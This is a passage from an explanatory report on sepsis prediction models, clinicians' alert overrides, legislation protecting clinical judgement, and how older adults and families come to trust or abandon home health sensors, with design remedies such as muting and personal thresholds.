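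Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | PPV per hospital encounter | High scores per one followed by sepsis within 12 hours | Median lead over clinicians |
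|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 13% | 35 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 26% | 26 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 25% | 22 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 20% | 21 | 3.2 hours |

The new version was better than the old one at every site. It also performed almost as well when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture of blood or another body fluid. In the cases it caught, it was typically hours ahead of those orders. (Doctors may have suspected sepsis before they ordered anything, so the true lead is probably shorter.)

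The two measures of false alerts differ because the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. A patient whose score stays high for six hours produces 24 high scores but counts only once in the positive predictive value per encounter. The per-encounter figure is more useful for deciding whom to put on a watchlist, while the per-score figure gives a better idea of the burden if staff have to respond to every high score.

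Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, also found a large gap between the two measures. They ran the second version silently at three Massachusetts hospitals, without adapting it to local patients. There were six false alerts for every true one when counted by patient, and 24 when counted by prediction.

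Among patients without sepsis, the model wrongly flagged about 32% of those over 69 but less than 1% of those under 34. Because of these extra false alerts, the PPV was lower in older patients (14%) than in younger ones (23%). This was despite sepsis being ten times as common in the older group, which should have made alerts more reliable. Clinicians on a ward of older people would therefore have good reason to be more sceptical of the same alert than those on a ward of young adults.

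Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and their simulations suggest that muting for eight hours would substantially reduce the number of alerts. However, when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same delay, the model became barely better than chance at distinguishing who would develop sepsis. Patients who later developed sepsis often triggered a false alert early in their stay, which muted the later alert that would have been correct.

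These findings are compatible, since muting can spare staff many interruptions and still hide some important alerts. Muting a second alert could be dangerous if everyone ignored the first, but the second might have added little if a nurse responded to the first by examining the patient and keeping a close watch.

Many US hospitals have not moved to the new version. Wong and colleagues report that, as of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Their study did not test whether either version improves patients' health.

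### Alerts about patients whom staff are already treating

Doctors' complaints suggest that redundant alerts are a common problem. In March 2022, researchers at Penn State surveyed trainee doctors about an older type of sepsis alert, based on fixed rules, that appeared whenever a doctor opened the chart of an adult who met the criteria. Of the 67 trainees who found the alert or its companion treatment guide unhelpful, 75% complained of alerts for patients who clearly did not have sepsis, and 69% said that patients with sepsis already had appropriate orders in place.

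The alert offered no way to record that treatment had begun. A doctor could ignore it, open the treatment guide or explain why the patient did not need treatment. A doctor who had already prescribed antibiotics would probably ignore it, and the alert would be logged as missed even though the patient was receiving good care.

Only 92 of the 673 trainees replied, and the percentages may exaggerate the dissatisfaction because annoyed doctors may have been more likely to reply. But the Swiss home nurses had a similar complaint. They judged most sensor alerts irrelevant to their patients' care.

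Nurses can also notice deterioration before a sensor detects it. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a trial of BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs, on a bone marrow transplant unit at UC Davis Health in California. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, said the alerts were vague and that nurses noticed the sickest patients' problems much faster. UC Davis chose not to adopt the device because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

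### Sepsis alerts in English hospitals

In England, most hospital sepsis alerts use simpler methods than data-driven algorithms. For *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*, an evaluation funded by the National Institute for Health and Care Research, Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues (2026) asked hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals, what they used. Of 85 trusts with electronic records, 59 had digital sepsis alerts, and 46 of these used the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. They found no evidence that any trust was using a data-driven algorithm.

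They also examined deaths among 607,980 patients in three trusts who had infections that can cause sepsis. Mortality was lower in all three after each trust introduced a screening tool. But mortality can fall for other reasons, such as better treatment or healthier patients, so they adjusted for earlier trends, the season, the time of admission and differences between patients. After these adjustments, the overall reduction was significant in only one trust, where the odds of death fell by 14%.

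That trust's alert used blood test results as well as vital signs, which may have made it more accurate. Mortality there had been rising before the alert, so there may also have been more room for improvement. Deaths did not fall in a comparison group of patients with upper digestive tract bleeding, so a general improvement in the hospital is a less likely explanation.

In the other two trusts, the tools were associated with lower mortality in older patients but not in younger ones. One of these tools was a paper form, so reminding staff to check for sepsis may have mattered more than the digital alert. The data also stop in January 2020, so they don't cover newer systems.

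Published summaries vary in how much of this they include. NIHR ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports a 14% reduction in mortality but does not mention any hospital where the overall effect was unclear.

Interviews with 22 staff help explain why the same alert can be useful in one department and not in another. Less experienced staff said alerts gave them more confidence to investigate and to call a senior colleague. Alerts were less useful to intensive care staff because senior doctors there already checked very ill patients frequently. Several people said heavy workloads delayed their response. The interviews included no junior doctors, who might have had the most to say about this.

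### What an override means

Hospitals often measure how clinicians respond to alerts by the override rate, the share of alerts they reject or bypass. The rates are very high for medication alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a range of 49% to 96% for warnings about drug interactions. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, causing clinicians to miss important alerts too.

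Overriding an alert can be a good decision. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that clinicians may override an alert because it is a duplicate, because the case is a known exception, or because they have made a justified clinical judgement.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes cause them to break down certain anti-inflammatory painkillers slowly. Clinicians were clearly not dismissing the alerts at random, since they overrode 60% of those for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and only about 4% of the rest. Many probably reasoned that the patient had already tolerated the drug. Family doctors may see more of these patients, which could explain why the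 override rate was 52% in family and internal medicine but 4% in emergency care. Earlier use does not rule out future harm, so some of the overrides may still have been mistakes.

Clinicians may also override an alert because they intend to act later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines an alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 of 1,243 times. In 650 of these overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible plans, but the log doesn't show whether anyone carried them out. Some clinicians left the decision to another doctor. That is reasonable if the other doctor knows about it, but it becomes dangerous when each assumes the other will act.

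### A wrong order for a dialysis patient

Clinicians find it harder to override an alert when a hospital protocol turns it into an instruction. Scientific American describes a case from a few years ago at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's computer system flagged her for sepsis. The nurse in charge told Adam Hart, another nurse, to take her to a room, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

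Hart noticed a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone. Her kidneys were not working properly, so he feared that a standard large dose of fluid would build up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, a drug that could raise her blood pressure without adding so much fluid.

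This is Hart's account. The hospital would not comment on the case, but said that AI tools support its staff's judgement and do not replace it. The report does not establish whether the woman had sepsis. If she did, the alert was accurate but the order was still dangerous. A sepsis score estimates only whether a patient has sepsis, so someone still has to judge whether she can safely receive a large volume of fluid. The protocol in this case seems to have omitted that step.

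Hart had the relevant information but no authority to change the treatment. He could only refuse to give the fluids, and the outcome depended on a doctor being close enough to hear him. On a quieter night, or with a less experienced nurse, the woman might have received them.

### Workload and blame

Even fairly accurate alerts can create too much work if staff have to answer every one. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. That would be a PPV of about 50%, much higher than Epic's model achieved in any of the studies above. But hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate each alert, which took nurses away from patients they already knew were at high risk. Kaiser said it tests its systems rigorously and leaves decisions to its care teams.

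Clinicians also have to consider what will happen to them if they are wrong. If a doctor dismisses a sepsis alert and the patient dies, the record will show that the doctor rejected a warning, whereas nobody may notice if the doctor follows the protocol and the patient receives unnecessary antibiotics. This gives the doctor a reason to treat people who probably do not have sepsis. In the US, Medicare's payment rules add to the pressure by rewarding hospitals for following standard steps in sepsis care. The TREWS researchers acknowledged that their alerts might lead to excessive antibiotic prescribing, but could not measure this.

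Audits can also make good care look slow. Some English staff told Honeyford and colleagues that they treated patients first and entered the details later, so they appeared to have missed targets such as giving antibiotics within an hour.

California Assemblymember Liz Ortega introduced AB 2575, a bill to protect clinicians who disagree with software, after hearing from health workers who felt trapped. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine*, she said workers could follow a tool that was wrong and be blamed for it, or "override the machine and then they risk retaliation".

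A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes two main protections. Employers could not punish workers for overriding or following the technology. If a tool harmed a patient, its developer or the hospital could not escape liability by arguing that a worker should have overridden it. Without the second protection, the right to override a tool can become a reason to blame workers who did not override it.

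Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026 but signed another bill, AB 1979, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The union National Nurses United said before the decision that AB 1979 preserves licensed professionals' ability to use their own judgement when software informs a patient's care. California clinicians therefore have a law that supports their judgement, but not AB 2575's protections against retaliation and blame.

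A federal bill, the *Right to Override Act* (2025), would require healthcare organisations to let clinicians override AI systems when appropriate. PolicySoup's *S. 2997 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still in committee. MeriTalk reported that the bill's sponsor, Senator Ed Markey, told a hearing about nurses who needed permission from a supervisor "three floors away" to override software. That permission could come too late for a patient like the woman in Nevada.

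## How trust grows or erodes over months of use

Clinicians who had recently used the TREWS sepsis tool were more likely to respond to its next alert. People at home also learn from each alert, but slowly and often from poor evidence, so they can end up trusting a system more or less than it deserves.

### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs in the situation at hand. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's abilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. As an example of distrust, they cite some paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not step in when the automatic navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

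Calibrated trust can be low. In the earlier example of daily home checks, only about one alert in 12 is real, so a daughter who expects one in 12 to be real has judged the system correctly. Persuading her to trust it more would make her judgement less accurate.

Lee and See also describe two other qualities of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the system's ability changes. A daughter's trust has poor resolution if she trusts a sensor that is right 90% of the time only slightly more than one that is right 30% of the time. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and moments. The woman with the mattress sensor might trust it to count her movements but not to recognise an infection, and might trust it less in the week after someone changed the sheets.

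People can base their trust in a system on what it has done so far, how it works, or why its designers built it. Lee and See report that trust tends to be stable when it is based on several of these, but can collapse easily when it is based on only one. Most older adults know little about how their sensors work, so their trust depends heavily on what they have seen the system do.

People who trust automation can still be careful. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a test of complacency about automation noticed 53% of its failures, compared with 19% for low scorers. This may be because trusting people adjust better to how well a system is working.

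### Compliance and reliance

Trust affects both compliance, which means acting on an alert, and reliance, which means taking the absence of alerts as a sign that all is well. A daughter complies when she phones her mother after a "Restless Night" alert, and relies on the system when she skips her usual call because no alert has come.

Plausibly, false alarms reduce compliance and missed events reduce reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a drifting target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. After practice, they completed 80 trials of 30 seconds each, half of which contained a failure.

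One group had no help, and the other three had an automated aid that gave a spoken alert when it detected a failure. The researchers told students in advance whether the aid was imperfect and, if so, which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Alerts that were real | Silences that were correct | Average response time to a real failure with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 seconds (no alert) |
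| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 0.37 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 1.69 seconds |

Misses reduced only students' reliance on the aid when it was silent. Students responded to the miss-prone aid's rare alerts as quickly as to the perfect aid's, but they kept checking the gauge when the aid gave no alert, and their joystick control got worse.

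False alarms made students rely less on both the aid's alerts and its silences. Students whose aid gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to a real alert as those with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also watched the gauge when the aid was silent, although it never missed a failure. Their average tracking error before any alert was 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group (a difference that could be chance) and roughly 100 to 130 for the other two groups. They were even worse at telling failures from safe readings than students who had no aid.

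Earlier experiments with simulated drones suggested the same thing, though the statistical evidence was weaker. In one that Dixon and colleagues describe, eye-tracking showed that frequent false alarms drew pilots' attention to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

One explanation is that people notice false alarms much more easily than misses, so they conclude that the whole system is unreliable. If this also happens at home, a daughter who receives many false alerts may respond slowly to the next one and start phoning to check even on days without alerts. She would then lose the peace of mind she may have installed the sensors to get.

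The experiment is only indirect evidence about families, however. The students were young, the task lasted 40 minutes, and failures occurred in half the trials. The screen also flashed red or green after every trial to show whether the student had been right, so students could learn about the misses. A daughter usually finds out the same day if an alert was false, but she gets no signal when the sensors miss a mild infection and may never learn of it.

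### How quickly expectations should change

An invented example gives a sense of how long it takes to learn from home alerts. Suppose the daughter starts out expecting eight in ten alerts to be real, perhaps because of an optimistic brochure. She holds this view as firmly as if she had already seen ten alerts, eight of them real. After she receives $n$ more alerts, of which $r$ are real, a simple model gives her new expectation:

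$$\text{expected share of real alerts} = \frac{8 + r}{10 + n}$$

If one in 12 alerts is real and one arrives every 18 days, her expectation might change like this:

| Alerts received | Real alerts | Time | Expected share of real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Start | 80% |
| 3 | 0 | 2 months | 62% |
| 6 | 1 | 3½ months | 56% |
| 12 | 1 | 7 months | 41% |
| 24 | 2 | 14 months | 29% |
| 48 | 4 | 28 months | 21% |

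After seven months, the daughter's estimate of the chance that an alert is real has halved, but it is still about five times too high. Her judgement is improving, though a company might see the change as lost trust that it needs to win back. In the earlier example, her three-hour visit brought ten hours of benefit if the alert was real, so it was worth making only when the chance of a real alert exceeded 30%. If she acted on her estimate, she would keep making visits for about a year even though they were not worth the time.

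Her starting confidence matters a great deal. If her initial 80% expectation had carried the weight of only two past alerts, it would have fallen to 19% after 12 alerts. Luck also matters, because about a third of families would receive no real alert among the first 12 and could reasonably wonder whether the system ever detects anything.

In the model, the daughter finds out whether each alert was real and gives them all equal weight. Real people probably do neither. An alert that brings help after her mother falls may outweigh 11 false ones, while a single false alert that brings an ambulance at night may make her mother unplug the sensors. The model also leaves out software updates, which can make past alerts a poor guide to future ones.

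It also treats each system separately, but a bad experience with one technology can make people distrust another. *Towards Designing for (Dis)Trust in Technologies for Aging* (Risvy, Theodoratos and Pradhan, 2026) reviewed 59 studies in which older adults talked about trusting technology. Good experiences tended to build trust gradually within a familiar brand or type of product. Bad experiences carried over more readily. For example, one woman became wary of her smartphone after someone hacked her Facebook account. The researchers drew this pattern from their interpretation of individual accounts, so it does not show how much faster distrust spreads.

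Trust can also recover. In one study that Risvy and colleagues reviewed, a man with cognitive impairment stopped using mobile phones for a while after his GPS phone failed during a walk. His partner later introduced a new phone, and he began to trust it after it had worked reliably for some time.

### What people judge a wearable by

Older adults often have no record of which alerts were true or false, so they judge a device by whatever evidence they can see. Meng and colleagues interviewed 31 people in China, aged 61 to 76, who had used health wearables for at least four months. Just over half had no more than a primary school education.

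Before they had much experience with a device, participants judged it by price, brand and appearance. One person, choosing between two devices with similar screens, bought the one that cost about four times as much because they thought the cheap one must be "more like a toy". Another trusted big brands not to cut corners. These guesses are sensible, since a large company has more to lose from a bad product, but they don't show how often a particular watch detects an irregular heartbeat in a 70-year-old.

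Once people started using a device, they were impressed by signs that it was doing something. One participant had suspected an earlier device of making up its data because it displayed only a heart rate. The new device showed curves and graphs, which the participant couldn't explain but took as proof that it was analyzing data. However, software can draw equally detailed curves from bad data.

Participants also liked numbers that changed quickly, for instance after a few steps. A quick change shows that the device is responding to movement, but not that its count is right. A watch that waits for several irregular pulse samples before sending an alert responds more slowly, but is less likely to send a false alert than one that reacts to the first.

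Lag, lost connections and discomfort lowered trust in the whole device. This was partly reasonable, because a watch that disconnects loses data and people may stop wearing one that pinches. But neither the app's speed nor the watch's comfort shows whether the sensor is accurate. One participant similarly assumed that a heavier device would have more sensitive sensors, and was willing to wear one for that reason.

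Over time, users came to judge their devices by whether the readings matched how they felt. One might believe a report of bad sleep only after waking up tired, while another checked the heart rate reading after exercise. One participant concluded that their device was accurate during a run but gave strange readings when they sat still. Lee and See recommend this kind of specific trust, but the participant's conclusion may be wrong, since movement can disturb a wrist sensor's signal.

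Judging a device by comparing its readings with how one feels is better than judging it by price or appearance, because the comparison at least uses the readings. But it is a poor check on alerts for atrial fibrillation, which people often cannot feel. It can also be circular, since a person may feel tired partly because the watch has just reported a bad night.

These habits can produce too much trust as easily as too little. Someone who buys an expensive watch, sees it update constantly and finds that its readings match their heartbeat on the stairs may assume that it would also detect a dangerous rhythm at night, although nothing they have seen tests that. Participants sometimes took automatic prompts as evidence that the device was thinking on their behalf, and the label "AI" made it seem more advanced.

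The interviews relied on people's memories, and the researchers did not test the devices, so they could not check whose trust was justified. All the participants had used a wearable for months, so the study did not include people who gave up in the first few weeks. Buyers elsewhere may pay attention to different things.

### The early British pilot

A British trial from the late 1990s shows how trust can survive many false alerts. *Exploring Technologies for Independent Living for Older People* (Porteus and Brownsell, 2000) describes a system that the housing provider Anchor Trust and the telecoms company BT tested in 22 older people's homes. It used motion sensors to compare each person's activity with their normal pattern. If something looked unusual, the system automatically phoned the resident, who could press 1 if they were well or 2 if they needed help. If the resident pressed 2 or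 did not answer, it phoned their chosen carers in turn.

In the pilot mentioned earlier, 46 of 61 alerts were false. Porteus and Brownsell report that none of the alerts required urgent help, so the other 15 were apparently not emergencies either. According to *Understanding Smart Home Sensor Data for Ageing in Place*, participants accepted a few false alarms but found too many of them intrusive, and persistent false alarms undermined their faith in the system.

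Even so, about 80% of participants were satisfied, 76% thought the sensitivity was "just right", and about 70% believed the system would detect it if they needed help. The low number of alerts probably helped. The trial collected more than 5,000 days of data across all participants, and the average participant received fewer than three alerts, about one every 12 weeks. In the updating example, three false alerts in a row lower an expectation of 80% only to 62%.

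Some residents received a disproportionate number of false alerts, and people reacted to them very differently. One resident said a neighbour had so many false calls, some bringing the warden out at odd hours, that she felt she was getting the blame. Another resident was out at a resource centre when the system detected no activity and phoned the family. The resident's son rang the warden, who knew where his parent was. The false alert left the resident with "a wonderful feeling of being secure" because it showed that people would respond.

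That resident had learned something true about the family and the warden, but nobody in the trial had evidence that the sensors could recognise an emergency. Two participants fell, but both pressed their ordinary alarms before the system had time to react. Porteus and Brownsell argue, plausibly, that the system would have raised the alarm if the participants had been unable to press the button, but the trial did not test this.

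One participant called the system "infallible", even though nobody came during the trial if none of a resident's carers could respond. A trial with 22 participants is too small to show how common such overtrust is. Porteus managed the project for Anchor Trust, though an academic from the University of Liverpool evaluated it independently.

### When people mistake silence for good health

False reassurance is the unjustified belief that all is well because a monitor is silent. The monitor may be silent because the person is healthy, but also because the battery is flat, the change is too small to cross the threshold, or the sensors cannot detect the problem. A watch that checks for atrial fibrillation can stay silent during a heart attack, and a motion sensor can't measure blood sugar.

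Experience does little to correct false reassurance because serious problems are rare. In the example of daily home checks, a decline begins on one day in 200. Even if the sensors were unplugged, the daughter would find that no decline began on 199 out of 200 days without an alert. With working sensors, a decline would begin on only about one in 1,900 such days, but she would need many years of them to notice the difference.

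The harm depends on what people stop doing. Suppose the daughter's daily phone calls would reveal 60 of every 100 declines (an invented figure). The sensors detect 90% of declines when they work, but they lose 22% of days, the share of nights missing from the Swiss mattress study, so on their own they would catch about 70. If she keeps calling, the calls and sensors together would catch about 88, assuming they miss cases independently. If she stops calling because the sensors make her feel safe, she loses most of the benefit of installing them.

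Some people protect themselves by relying on a technology only partly. In one study in the review by Risvy and colleagues, an older adult used a password manager but kept a separate copy of the passwords, and saw this as a sign that they didn't trust it. A daughter who has sensors installed but still phones on Sundays is acting similarly. Her low reliance is a sensible precaution, though it may look like distrust in a survey.

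### Why people stop using monitors

People stop using monitoring systems for many reasons besides loss of trust. In Tele-HF, a US trial of automated telemonitoring for people recently hospitalized with heart failure, about 14% of the patients who received the system never used it, and only about 55% were still using it at least three times a week by the end (I.M. Matters, *Telemonitoring no more effective than usual care after hospitalization in heart failure*, 2010). Use was this low even though staff encouraged patients and gave them considerable support.

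Other heart failure programmes kept people involved for longer. In *Mobile Phone-Based Telemonitoring for Heart Failure Management*, a 2012 trial, 33 of 50 patients completed at least 80% of their daily readings over six months, and use declined only slightly. Use was relatively low in the first week because some patients were still travelling home or needed technical help. Some later gaps came from faults or from holidays when patients left the equipment behind.

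People may also keep measuring after they stop looking at the results. *Patterns in the Use of Heart Failure Telemonitoring* followed 150 Dutch patients, 74% of whom sent in their weight at least three times a week for at least 42 weeks of the year. Over the same year, the share who visited their online health record fell from 93% to 39%. In the smart-home study by Fritz and colleagues, 46 of the 48 participants kept their sensors for the full six months, but participants answered only 9% of the alerts themselves.

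Recent studies of wearables also differ widely in their findings on continued use. *Longitudinal and Combined Smartwatch and Ecological Momentary Assessment* (2025) followed 47 older adults, some with cognitive impairment. *Feasibility, adherence and usability of an observational digital health study* (2025) covered 228 people aged 18 to 84. *Deployment of an Activity Monitoring Program to Complement a Clinical Intervention* (2026) covered 20 veterans with Gulf War illness who received smartwatches. The largest of these studies, *Predicting Engagement Patterns With Connected Wearable Devices in a Health System* (Clark, Gresham and colleagues, 2025), used the records of 8,616 patients in Los Angeles who had linked a device to their medical record.

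| Study | Period | Continued use |
|---|---|---|
| *Longitudinal and Combined Smartwatch and Ecological Momentary Assessment* | 4 weeks | Average wear was 21 hours a day and never fell below 20 |
| *Feasibility, adherence and usability of an observational digital health study* | 8 weeks | The share wearing the watch fell from 96% to 79% |
| *Deployment of an Activity Monitoring Program to Complement a Clinical Intervention* | 26 weeks | 60% wore the watch for the whole period |
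| Clark and colleagues | 1 year | 68% still had a connected device |

Each study measured something different, so these figures do not form a single curve. Clark and colleagues excluded patients with less than a week of data, so they missed the people who gave up almost immediately. Their data also included steps counted by phones, so some of the 68% may simply have kept carrying their phones.

Age does not seem to be the main reason people stop. The patients in Los Angeles were 45 on average, but those aged 56 and over disconnected at a rate 21% lower than those aged 18 to 34. *Digital, Personalized Clinical Trials Among Older Adults*, a 2025 analysis of three trials, found that people aged 55 and over wore their Fitbits for an average of 20.7 hours a day, compared with 20.3 hours for all participants. However, all of these people had chosen to link a device or join a trial, and few of them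 may have been as frail as the people families buy sensors for.

If distrust made people stop using a device, they would tend to stop after false alerts or implausible readings, even when they were well and the device was working. Usage figures alone cannot show whether this happened. Six of the eight veterans who stopped early had worn their watches for about 20 hours a day until then, so they seem to have stopped abruptly rather than lost interest gradually. Either a bad experience with the watch or a broken strap could explain this.

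Boredom is a likely cause of declining use when readings rarely change. *Feasibility of a noninvasive heart failure telemonitoring system* (2024) notes that in earlier studies, use peaked after one or two months and then gradually declined. It also reports that daily checks can distress patients when nothing has changed for a long time or they see no benefit. In *Challenges of Telemonitoring Programs for Complex Chronic Conditions*, use stayed fairly stable among people with heart failure but dropped markedly after the second month among those with high blood pressure or diabetes. People with heart failure may have seen more point in daily readings, but the other two groups had only ten and two people.

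Other people find the equipment too much trouble. *A real-world feasibility study* asked people with mild Alzheimer's disease and a comparison group to record brain activity and take cognitive tests at home for a year. Of the participants, 18.5% withdrew, most often because their circumstances had changed or because the technology and the study's demands overwhelmed them. Some gave up only the sleep headband, which they found uncomfortable, though they may still have trusted its measurements.

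People can also drop out because a programme ends or changes its rules. Only half of the 24 people in *Feasibility and Acceptability of Community-Based Telehealth to Prevent Long-Term Care Readmission* completed 24 weeks of monitoring. Some lost interest, but others lost their eligibility for the services involved. In *Feasibility of large-scale deployment of multiple wearable sensors in Parkinson's disease* (2017), the number of Dutch participants fell rapidly after the 13-week study period. They may have missed the researchers' support or felt that they had done what they agreed to do. People who are asked to wear sensors for years may not behave as they did during a short study.

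Illness is the most important cause of dropout to recognise, because it can be mistaken for indifference. In *The Benefits of Technology for Engaging Aging Adults*, a trial of tablet computers, health problems or death accounted for 63% of participants lost after six months among those in assisted living, compared with 33% in senior housing and 11% in rural areas. The tablets were not health monitors, but frail people are likely to leave monitoring programmes for the same reasons.

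A gap in someone's readings may even be an early sign of illness. *Association of Adherence to Weight Telemonitoring With Health Care Use and Death* analysed 538 people with heart failure and found that when they weighed themselves more regularly one week, they were less likely to go into hospital or die the next. Regular weighing may have helped them notice problems, but people who were getting worse may also have felt too ill to step on the scales. If the woman with the mattress sensor has always answered her messages and suddenly stops, she may be tired of false alerts, or she may need someone to check on her that day.

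## Changes to design and staffing that have been tried

Of the remedies tried, having staff check alerts and phone people has the strongest evidence, but it is expensive. Most of the others are meant to reduce the number of alerts or make each one easier to use, and few researchers have measured whether they change what people do.

| Change | Failure it addresses | Best evidence so far | Main cost or risk |
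|---|---|---|---|
| Merging and muting repeats | Too many alerts | Alert counts without a comparison group | A new problem may go unnoticed |
| Personal thresholds | Irrelevant alerts | Clinicians' ratings of relevance | Staff time, and missed slow declines |
| Ranking by urgency | Slow or wasted responses | Mostly proposals | A serious case may rank low |
| Showing signal quality and source | Disbelief and false reassurance | Interviews, and experiments on other tasks | Maintenance visits |
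| Training | Misunderstanding | Staff accounts | Repeated sessions |
| Design with older adults | Unsuitable channels and displays | Interviews and workshops | Months of meetings |
| Staff who check alerts | Unopened alerts, or nobody able to act | Comparisons of walking, decline and length of stay, one of them randomised | Wages |

### Merging and muting alerts

Merging combines alerts that probably have the same cause. In the US smart-home study, Fritz and colleagues turned a "Restless Night" alert and a "Changing Sleep Routine" alert from the same night into one message with one survey. Their software also muted repeats of the same type of alert for a week, so with six types, each home could receive at most about six alerts a week.

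The homes still averaged nearly four alerts a week, so each type of alert went out, on average, in almost two weeks out of three. This suggests that the thresholds were too sensitive, which muting can't correct. Every home in the study had muting, so the study can't show whether muting made people more likely to respond.

Muting also suppresses some real alerts, as the earlier example of daily home checks illustrates. Each resident triggers an alert about every 18 days. If the system ignores the six days after each alert, it ignores about a quarter of all days. Alerts fall from 1,085 to about 820, but the number of declines flagged on the day they begin also falls, from 90 to about 68. The PPV stays at 8% because muting removes real and false alerts in equal proportion. Muting probably works better in real homes, where a single cause, such as a visiting grandchild, can trigger false alerts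 several nights in a row.

The harm from muting alerts depends on the health problem. A decline that lasts three weeks will usually still be there when the muting ends, so the alert arrives up to six days late. Falls need a prompt response, so it makes sense to exempt fall alerts from muting. It also makes sense to end the muting early if a change gets much larger.

### Fitting thresholds to the person

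Personal thresholds are meant to prevent irrelevant alerts. In the Swiss home-nursing study, nurses chose each patient's thresholds with informal caregivers and, where possible, the patient, but Cohen and colleagues found that the nurses still judged 55% of the alerts irrelevant. Thresholds based on someone's usual habits don't allow for harmless exceptions, such as a late evening with a friend.

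A baseline that covers only recent days can also hide a slow decline. Suppose a system compares today's activity with the average of the previous 14 days and sends an alert if it has dropped by more than 20%. A woman's activity falls steadily from 100 points by one point a day. From two weeks into the decline, the average stays 7.5 points above the current day's figure. That gap exceeds 20% of the average only when her activity drops below 30, so (ignoring daily ups and downs) she loses 70% of her activity over ten weeks before the system sends an alert. A second comparison, with a month when she was well, would trigger an alert after three weeks.

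Feedback from staff can show which alert rules need changing. At the University of Missouri, clinicians rated sensor alerts and recorded what they had done about each one, and researchers used the comments to refine the system. In one sample of 385 alerts, 33.3% were clinically relevant, compared with 43.2% in a second sample of 88. The increase is encouraging but could be due to chance, as the true change could plausibly range from a slight worsening to an improvement of 21 percentage points. The change in clinicians may also have affected the result, since seven commented on the first sample and only three on the second.

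Software could help nurses like those in the Swiss study predict the effect of a wider limit by rerunning the past three months of data with that limit and listing the alerts that would disappear.

### Ranking alerts by urgency

Fritz and colleagues propose that nurses and health workers concentrate on the most serious alerts and the people at highest risk, while relatives or brief check-ins cover smaller changes. They have not tested this. Ranking alerts well would be hard, because nurses in their study recommended same-day or urgent care only ten or eleven times, or for about one alert in 450.

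An easier change is to send different alerts at different speeds. In a Missouri trial in assisted living (housing with some on-site care), nurses received one email each morning about the previous 24 hours, but fall alerts arrived immediately. McKnight's Senior Living quotes a sample morning message: "Resident 14, apartment 6, increase in bed restlessness during the night." This costs very little and interrupts nurses less. However, the trial tested the whole system, so nobody knows how much the timing contributed.

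### Showing signal quality and the source of an alert

Nurses often need to know more about where an alert came from. *Testing Telehealth Using Technology-Enhanced Nurse Monitoring* (Grant, Rockwood and Stennes, 2014) describes nurses who struggled to draw clinical conclusions from data such as movement and to combine information from three separate telehealth applications. The Swiss nurses sometimes had to call the data centre to find out what an alert meant. They could see that an emergency alert had gone out, but not whether anyone had asked the family to help. A line such as "Daughter phoned at 10.15, no answer" would take little work to add.

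Reporting signal quality takes more work because somebody has to fix the faults it reveals. In one of the English council areas that Wherton and colleagues studied, installers watched for sensors that had gone offline, contacted the family and visited if necessary. In another, staff could not check batteries remotely and visited every home twice a year, which is about four visits a week for 100 homes. One home care worker could stick a fallen sensor back on the wall but did not know whether it was pointing the right way.

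People also need this information when no alert arrives. Fritz and colleagues told participants at the start that a lack of alerts did not mean they were healthy. One woman with recent symptoms still took the lack of alerts as a sign that she was well. A regular message saying which sensors are working, and which problems they can't detect, might work better than a single warning, but this is untested.

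### Training staff

All of the Swiss nurses wanted more than their two hours of training. One said she was left alone with the system and got no answer when it kept sending irrelevant alerts, until "you give up". More training might have helped her change the settings, but it would not have made the alerts she was receiving more relevant.

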